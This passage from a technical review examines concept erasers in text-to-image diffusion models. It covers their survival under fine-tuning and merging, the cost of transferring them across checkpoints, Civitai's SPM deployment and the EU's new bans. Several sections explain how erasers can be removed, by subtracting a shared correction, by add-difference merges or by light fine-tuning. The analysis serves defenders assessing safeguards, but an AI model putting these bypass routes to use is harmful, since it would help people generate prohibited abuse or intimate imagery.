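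ResAlign also tends to produce distorted, mosaic-like pictures for harmful prompts. Replacing its harmful loss with ESD's avoids this but erases less, leaving 6.1% before fine-tuning and 11.8% after a LoRA trained on DiffusionDB. Li, Gu and colleagues also applied ResAlign to two community models. After LoRA training on DiffusionDB, the rates were 8.7% for AnythingXL and 6.7% for PonyDiffusion. They erased each model separately, so these results show that the method works on other models but don't test whether an eraser trained on one model transfers to another.

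*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) instead hardens a model after another method has erased the concept. Its method, PGU, finds the directions that visually similar concepts use inside the U-Net, then trains the erased model for another 100 steps without changing the weights along those directions. Pearls and ping-pong balls worked better as the similar concepts for golf balls than tennis balls and footballs did.

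To test it, Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned on ten sets of pictures in turn, starting with concepts close to the erased one. They took this design from *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025). They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 to avoid contaminating the test with v1.4's own output. The table shows the highest recognition rate during fine-tuning. They counted a concept as revived if that rate reached 30% and its CLIP score came close to plain v1.4's.

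| Eraser on v1.4 | Van Gogh, peak (%) | Golf ball, peak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| ESD-u with PGU | 28.6 | 40.0 |
| ESD-u with Meta-Unlearning | 35.2 | 22.5 |
| ESD-x | 19 | 55 |
| Receler | 0 | 20 |

PGU restricts the direction of weight changes only during its own 100 steps. A user who fine-tunes the published model can change the weights in any direction, so the restriction doesn't support Aladawi and colleagues' claim that PGU guarantees later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. In their test, PGU only delayed the return of golf balls, while Van Gogh stayed just under the threshold. Meta-Unlearning, an earlier method that also simulates fine-tuning, did better on golf balls and worse on Van Gogh, and took about two hours to train, compared with six minutes for PGU. The test covers only two concepts on one base model.

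Receler uses adapters, as SPMs do, and neither erased concept returned even without hardening. This may be because the fine-tuning left the adapters untouched. However, an adapter left in place doesn't always keep working, since Kim and colleagues' second LoRA learned to counteract the first.

### What merging does to a built-in eraser

Merging involves no training that could undo the eraser, but combining the weights can still weaken or remove it. The calculations here rely on linear reasoning, and there appears to be no published test of a built-in eraser on merged checkpoints.

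Suppose one parent is W + E + Δ_A, which has the eraser, and the other is W + Δ_B, which doesn't. A weighted sum with a share α of the erased parent gives

W + αE + αΔ_A + (1 − α)Δ_B

Merging with an unerased model at α = 0.5 keeps half of the correction E, and three such merges in a row keep 12.5%. If both parents descend from the same erased base, the merge keeps all of E.

Half the correction may still be enough, since an ideal eraser with η = 1 can lose half its effect before the concept returns. But if the unerased parent has strengthened the concept to 3d, averaging 3d with the erased parent's −d gives d, the same strength as in plain v1.4. The effects of dilution may also appear under attack before they appear with ordinary prompts, as the weakness of a modest correction did in the task-vector experiments.

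An "add difference" merge, A + α(B − C), depends on which of the three checkpoints contain the eraser:

| Checkpoints with the eraser | Correction in the merge | At α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | E | E |
| B only | αE | E |
| C only | −αE | −E |
| A and B | (1 + α)E | 2E |
| A and C | (1 − α)E | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 |
| All three | E | E |

C is usually B's own base. If that base is an erased checkpoint, the eraser cancels in B − C, and A gains B's new abilities without the eraser. But if B's training undid a fraction ρ of the eraser's weight change E, B − C contains −ρE, so the merge adds a small change to A that works against the eraser. An A with the eraser built in would then keep only (1 − αρ)E.

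Having the eraser only in C is even worse, because the merge then subtracts it. Kim and colleagues came close to testing this when they subtracted their nudity LoRA from v1.4. In the sample images, the resulting model generated nudity from a suggestive prompt that didn't specify it.

Some merge recipes take the text encoder from only one parent. These merges may keep an eraser built into the encoder in full or lose it completely, regardless of the proportions in which they mix the parents' U-Nets.

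### When to load the eraser again

Lyu and colleagues' pictures and the tests of replacement encoders on DreamShaper and Protogen support loading an eraser after fine-tuning or merging. The fine-tuning experiments in this section test building one in beforehand, and their results are mostly discouraging for ESD, encouraging for UCE under harmless training, and promising for ResAlign.

Unusually, researchers have tested AdvUnlearn both before and after a model was modified. It kept 61% of its effect on Protogen and 41% on DreamShaper when it was swapped in as a replacement encoder. When it was built in before fine-tuning, it kept 75% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 18% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. The first two figures come from optimised prompts and the last two from ordinary ones, so they don't show which order works better.

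Loading an eraser again should help most when a change to the model has removed part of E. After a weighted merge with an unerased model, loading the same correction as an adapter at γ = 1 − α would restore all of E. After harmless fine-tuning, the right strength would be γ = ρ, but ρ is unknown. Loading a second full-strength eraser over an intact one doubles the correction and risks more damage to other pictures, so an operator would have to measure how often the concept appears before choosing γ.

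Kim and colleagues propose a cleaner solution, Modular LoRA, which keeps the eraser in a separate file, removes it during fine-tuning and puts it back afterwards. The fine-tune then has no eraser to counteract, and the result again has the form W + Δ + E. They report that this keeps harmful content from returning and doesn't make the model worse at its new task. The method suits a platform that runs the fine-tuning itself, since whoever trains the model needs the unerased weights.

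If the eraser is a replacement text encoder and fine-tuning altered it, reloading the original erased encoder could restore some of the protection. Reloading it will have no effect if the U-Net has instead learned to generate the concept from the vectors that encoder produces.

Reloading is also unlikely to be enough when someone has trained the model on the erased concept itself, as in Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth tests, because fine-tuning may have strengthened the concept or attached it to a new identifier.

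## What transfer means for distributing erasers

A platform that hosts many checkpoints would like to train each eraser once and use it on all of them. The savings depend on how many models can share the eraser, how many images they generate and how much testing each model needs.

### What training once saves

Lyu and colleagues estimated how many hours one NVIDIA A100 processor would need to erase c concepts from n models. Their example has 20 concepts and five models, and each model generates 60 images.

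| Method | Preparation and training (hours) | Generation (seconds per image) | Total in the example (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 1.2c | 3 + 0.15c | 24.5 |
| ESD | 0.7cn | 3 | 70.25 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.4cn | 3 | 40.25 |
| Selective Amnesia | 20n + 40cn | 3 | 4,100.25 |

Training an SPM to erase one concept takes 1.2 hours, however many models share it. ESD takes 0.7 hours per model and Concept Ablation takes 0.4. An SPM therefore needs less training time than ESD for two or more models. It needs the same time as Concept Ablation for three models and less for four or more.

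Lyu and colleagues also claim a speed-up of more than 160 times, but that figure applies only to the comparison with Selective Amnesia. In the same example, SPMs are 2.9 times as fast as ESD and 1.6 times as fast as Concept Ablation.

The nudity SPM trained for 15,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000, so it should have taken about six hours if training time grows in proportion to steps. If ESD still takes 0.7 hours per model, the SPM saves time only from the ninth model onward. Only models that can load the same SPM file count towards that total, so a platform that offers both v1 and SDXL checkpoints has to train the SPM twice.

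The saving shrinks further with use because each loaded SPM adds 0.15 seconds to every image. With 20 SPMs, an image takes six seconds instead of three. In the five-model example, SPMs save 46 hours of training compared with ESD, but the extra generation time cancels that saving after 55,200 images, or about 11,000 per model. A popular service could reach that number quickly. An operator can avoid the delay by permanently adding the SPMs' changes to each checkpoint's weights, but this disables the prompt gate.

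Fast methods such as SPEED weaken the economic case for reusing erasers more than any of this. At the speed Li and colleagues report, SPEED could erase 100 celebrities from each of 1,000 checkpoints in under an hour and a half. Transfer saves much more time for an eraser like AdvUnlearn's text encoder, which takes almost 20 hours to train.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), another method in Lyu and colleagues' comparison, needs no training. It steers each image away from unwanted concepts during generation, which raises the time per image from 3 seconds to 3.3. At that rate, the 300 images in the example would take about 0.3 hours, although the paper gives 1.1. On v1.4, SLD lowered the CLIP score for Van Gogh to 54.6, close to the SPM's 51.8. But it changed pictures in the style of four other artists more than the SPM did, with FIDs of 70 to 124 compared with 35 to 62.

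Transfer doesn't have to work on every checkpoint to save training time. Suppose a platform has n checkpoints and the SPM fails on a fraction q of them, each of which then gets an SPM of its own. The training cost per concept is

1.2(1 + qn) hours

With 100 checkpoints, this takes less than ESD's 70 hours if at most 57 need retraining, and less than Concept Ablation's 40 hours if at most 32 do. But the platform has to find out which checkpoints need retraining.

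### The cost of testing each checkpoint

Lyu and colleagues leave testing out of their efficiency comparison. In their evaluation on v1.4, they generated 800 images per concept. Generating that many on one derived checkpoint, both with and without an SPM, would take about 1.4 hours, longer than training the SPM.

Other erasers need testing too, so a fair comparison includes testing for all of them. The table does this for the example of 20 concepts and five models. In the first test, the operator loads one SPM at a time. In the second, all 20 SPMs are active together, as on a platform that uses them all, which slows generation.

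| | SPM (hours) | ESD (hours) | Concept Ablation (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total without testing | 24.5 | 70.25 | 40.25 |
| Total with erasers tested one at a time | 161 | 204 | 174 |
| Total with all erasers tested together | 225 | 204 | 174 |

With separate tests, the SPM's saving over ESD falls from 65% to 21%, and its saving over Concept Ablation falls from 39% to 7%. With all 20 loaded, SPMs have the highest total of any option. These totals don't include images for measuring damage to other concepts.

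A platform could screen checkpoints with a much shorter test. If 300 images contain no failures, the true failure rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). Generating 300 images with one SPM takes about 16 minutes, so 1,000 checkpoints would need about 260 hours per concept. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take ten times as long.

However, no platform can test every model its users might create. If the site lets users add LoRAs, each pairing of a checkpoint and a LoRA is in effect a new derived checkpoint. A site with 1,000 of each has a million pairs, and even more combinations if users load several LoRAs at once or change their strengths. The operator would have to test a sample and rely on transfer for the rest. The sample should include the LoRAs most likely to strengthen the erased concept, because testing only harmless ones would make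 the eraser look more reliable than it is.

### How Civitai has used SPMs

Civitai hosts other people's checkpoints and LoRAs for download and runs an image generator on its own servers. In April 2024, four months after the SPM paper appeared, Civitai announced what it called its SPM technology, which it said could stop a model from producing child sexual abuse material and other harmful content. Civitai aimed to remove the concept of children from models that had also learned adult sexual material, so that they couldn't combine the two. It described its tests as promising but gave no figures, and was still considering whether to publish the code.

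The company later did so under the name CivitAI, crediting Lyu and colleagues' original code and adding configurations for training SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Pony Diffusion. It recommends a graphics card with 20 GB of memory for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 48 GB for SDXL.

Pony's most widely used version is a fine-tune of SDXL, so an SPM trained on SDXL should load on it. The separate configuration for Pony suggests that Civitai trained new SPMs for it, perhaps because the SDXL ones didn't work well enough. But Civitai gives no reason, and the configuration may be for people who prefer to train on the model they use. The instructions don't mention configurations for individual fine-tunes such as DreamShaper, so Civitai may rely on transfer within each family.

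Civitai merges several SPMs into one for its own generator, but its instructions don't specify the arithmetic, which matters. In each layer, an SPM's weight change is the product of its correction and its detector, E = v_sig v_regᵀ. Adding the changes of two SPMs gives E₁ + E₂, which generally no longer fits into a single pair of vectors. If a merging tool adds the vectors instead, the result is

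(v_sig,1 + v_sig,2)(v_reg,1 + v_reg,2)ᵀ = E₁ + E₂ + v_sig,1 v_reg,2ᵀ + v_sig,2 v_reg,1ᵀ

The last two terms are a side effect. When the detector for one concept fires, the layer also applies the correction for the other.

Even without merging, several SPMs do more damage than one. On v1.4, the FID for pictures of legislators rose from 7.4 with only the Snoopy SPM to 16.0 when Lyu and colleagues added Mickey and 20.7 when they added SpongeBob. When ESD erased all three, the FID was 74.0. CivitAI advises users to test a merged SPM on the situations its parts were trained for and refine it until it works better, but publishes no scores of its own.

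The best public record of how Civitai used SPMs comes from Thorn, a nonprofit that works to protect children from sexual abuse. In April 2024, Civitai and several other AI companies agreed to follow child-safety principles and report their progress. Thorn bases its reports on what the companies tell it and has not audited that information.

*Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) found that Civitai was using SPMs only for models that ran on its own servers. People who downloaded a checkpoint got it without the eraser. Civitai restricted certain models to on-site generation, where it could apply SPMs and filter prompts, but had not yet covered every hosted model derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It also had no automated filtering of the generated images, so an SPM failure could go unnoticed unless a person reviewed the image.

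Civitai wasn't testing what newly uploaded models could generate, either. It told Thorn that it lacked the hardware to test uploads at that scale, but hoped to have a trial system "later this year".

Thorn's fourth report covers April 2024 to April 2025. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports that by the end of that period, Civitai wanted to extend SPMs to all the models on its site, including downloads. It had applied its approach to "a single series of models" and was testing it on the wider Stable Diffusion 1.5 family. The trial system for uploads was still expected later in the year, about 12 months behind schedule.

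Civitai also told Thorn that it had taken down 282 models capable of generating prohibited material and allowed 15 of them back after adding safeguards. It didn't say whether those safeguards were SPMs. Removal was evidently much more common than repair, although some uploaders may not have wanted a repaired version.

This slow expansion is a reason to doubt that SPMs can be added to every checkpoint without further work. It isn't strong evidence that transfer failed, because Civitai may also have lacked staff or hardware, or faced objections from the models' makers. Neither report gives failure rates for SPMs on any checkpoint, and it is unclear whether Civitai had extended them to downloads by 2026.

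### Three ways to distribute an eraser

Civitai's on-site generator and its downloads need different kinds of protection because anyone who downloads a model can change its weights. The table compares three ways to distribute an eraser and divides downloads into two cases.

| Route | Who can remove the eraser | What a claim of transfer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The host applies it on its own servers | Only the host | Few failures on every checkpoint offered, including with users' LoRAs and with prompts written to defeat the eraser |
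| A download includes it as a separate file | Anyone, by not loading the file | Suppression on that checkpoint at the recommended settings |
| A download has it merged into the weights | Anyone who can subtract it, train it away or find an unedited copy | Suppression at a constant strength, including after more fine-tuning and merging |
| Users add it themselves | The user | Suppression on the user's own checkpoint with ordinary prompts, and little damage to other pictures |

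**A host that generates the images itself** has the most control. It can raise γ for a checkpoint where the eraser is too weak, replace the eraser or withdraw the model. It can also combine the eraser with prompt and image filters, as Lyu and colleagues recommend. If the eraser lets through 5% of prohibited images and the image filter misses 10% of those, only 0.5% reach the user. In practice the filter may miss a larger share, because images that get past the eraser could be unusual in ways that also make them harder for the filter to detect.

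But this route has a large gap if the same site lets people download the unedited checkpoint, because a user whose request fails on the site can run the model on their own computer. Restricting a checkpoint to on-site generation, as Civitai does with some models, closes that gap only if no other site offers the file.

**Including the eraser in a download** protects people who don't want to see certain content, but does little to stop people who do. With a separate file, the user's software could keep the prompt gate, but users lose this advantage if they load the SPM as an ordinary LoRA.

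Merging the eraser into the weights prevents users from switching it off by accident. But fine-tuning may still bring the concept back, and the host can't correct a failure in copies that people have already downloaded. The host would also have to persuade the model's maker to accept a version that renders some things differently.

If a host reuses one eraser by adding the same change E to every checkpoint, anyone with an edited and an unedited copy of one checkpoint can subtract one from the other to get E, then remove it from all the rest. Training a separate eraser for each checkpoint avoids this weakness, but it doesn't stop people from finding unedited copies.

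A host also has to consider LoRAs, which people usually share separately from checkpoints. An eraser in the checkpoint may not suppress a concept that a LoRA adds later. LoRAShield instead places the protection in the shared LoRA.

**Users who add an eraser themselves** are the easiest group to serve because they want it to work. A school might load a nudity SPM onto its chosen checkpoint, or an illustrator might use one to avoid imitating a particular artist. An SPM for v1.4 is only 1.7 MB, and the public code links to ready-made ones for nudity, several cartoon characters and styles such as Van Gogh's. Users can test one on their own prompts and raise its strength if necessary. Even sample images are useful evidence for these users if the images come from the checkpoint they plan to use.

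Distributing erasers to users does little for artists, copyright holders or people whose likeness appears in a model, because it depends on the cooperation of the person making the images. These groups would have to persuade a host to apply the eraser.

Lyu and colleagues imagine a library of SPMs from which an operator picks the ones it needs under local law. They trained one SPM to erase only Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* from v1.4, then used a copy-detection score to measure how similar the edited model's images were to the original model's. The similarity was 0.04 for the erased print and 0.77 for Hokusai's *Red Fuji*. With such an eraser, a host could in principle respond to a complaint about one picture without erasing the artist's whole style. But nobody seems to have measured whether so narrow an eraser stays precise on a derived checkpoint, where a small change in the detector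 could leave the target intact or damage similar pictures.

### Do the new EU bans apply to model hosts?

From 2 December 2026, the European Union will ban AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The Slovenian regulator's guide, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same date and lists the banned activities as placing such systems on the market, putting them into service and using them.

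The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, distinguishes between a system's provider and its deployer, who uses it. Under the regulation, a provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to generate the prohibited material. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification.

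A host that runs its own image generator probably counts as a provider, because it offers the public a working AI system under its own name. Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, mentions following up and reporting misuse as possible safeguards for providers that keep control of a system through a platform or web interface.

The position of a site that only offers other people's checkpoints for download is less clear. The provisions that set out these duties cover providers and deployers but create no separate duty for hosts. Under the AI Act, a provider is roughly someone who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, which describes the uploader better than the site. The Act also treats a model as a component of an AI system, so it is uncertain whether a file of weights is covered. But recital 12 mentions open-source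 releases when it discusses what corrections a provider can reasonably make, so the lawmakers evidently didn't mean to exclude everything people can download.

An open-source licence is unlikely to be a defence in itself. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the Act's exclusion for open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices, although this guidance predates the two new bans. A host that merges an eraser into someone else's checkpoint and publishes the result under its own name might look more like a provider. Other laws, including criminal law, can apply to hosts whatever their status under these bans.

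Deployers have a narrower duty. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of generating or manipulating the prohibited material. A person who makes lawful pictures with an unprotected checkpoint doesn't have to add an eraser.

According to recital 12 of the regulation, a provider's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output "in each specific case". The recital's examples include data cleaning, prompt guardrails and content filters. It doesn't name concept erasers, but the list is open. On this wording, a provider would need failure rates for the system it offers. Good results on v1.4 would be weak support for the same eraser on DreamShaper, and a few sample images from DreamShaper would hardly be enough either.

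An SPM on its own might also fall short of the state of the art, because some later methods resist optimised prompts better. Providers have to consider foreseeable ways to bypass a safeguard without significant technical modification. Leaving out an optional eraser file is surely one such way, but it is unclear from the recital whether subtracting a merged eraser or fine-tuning for a few minutes would also count.

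The bans allow nudes that don't show an identifiable person and drawings that aren't realistic, so they don't require a general nudity eraser. They also don't cover Snoopy or Van Gogh's style. But a nudity eraser could be a practical way to comply with the ban on intimate images, because such an image combines a person's likeness with nudity, and removing either would prevent it. A host can't train an eraser in advance for every person whose face someone might add with a LoRA, whereas one nudity eraser could in principle cover them all. But it would also block lawful nudes, and it would have to keep working on checkpoints that have strengthened the nudity concept.

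Generating child sexual abuse material to test a safeguard may itself be a crime. Recital 13 allows for legitimate testing to check compliance with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence. Where it doesn't, a host could use harmless pictures to test whether an eraser removes one of the two component concepts, as Civitai's approach was meant to do. This test can show that the eraser has failed to transfer to a checkpoint, but it can't measure how often a determined user would still manage to generate abuse material.
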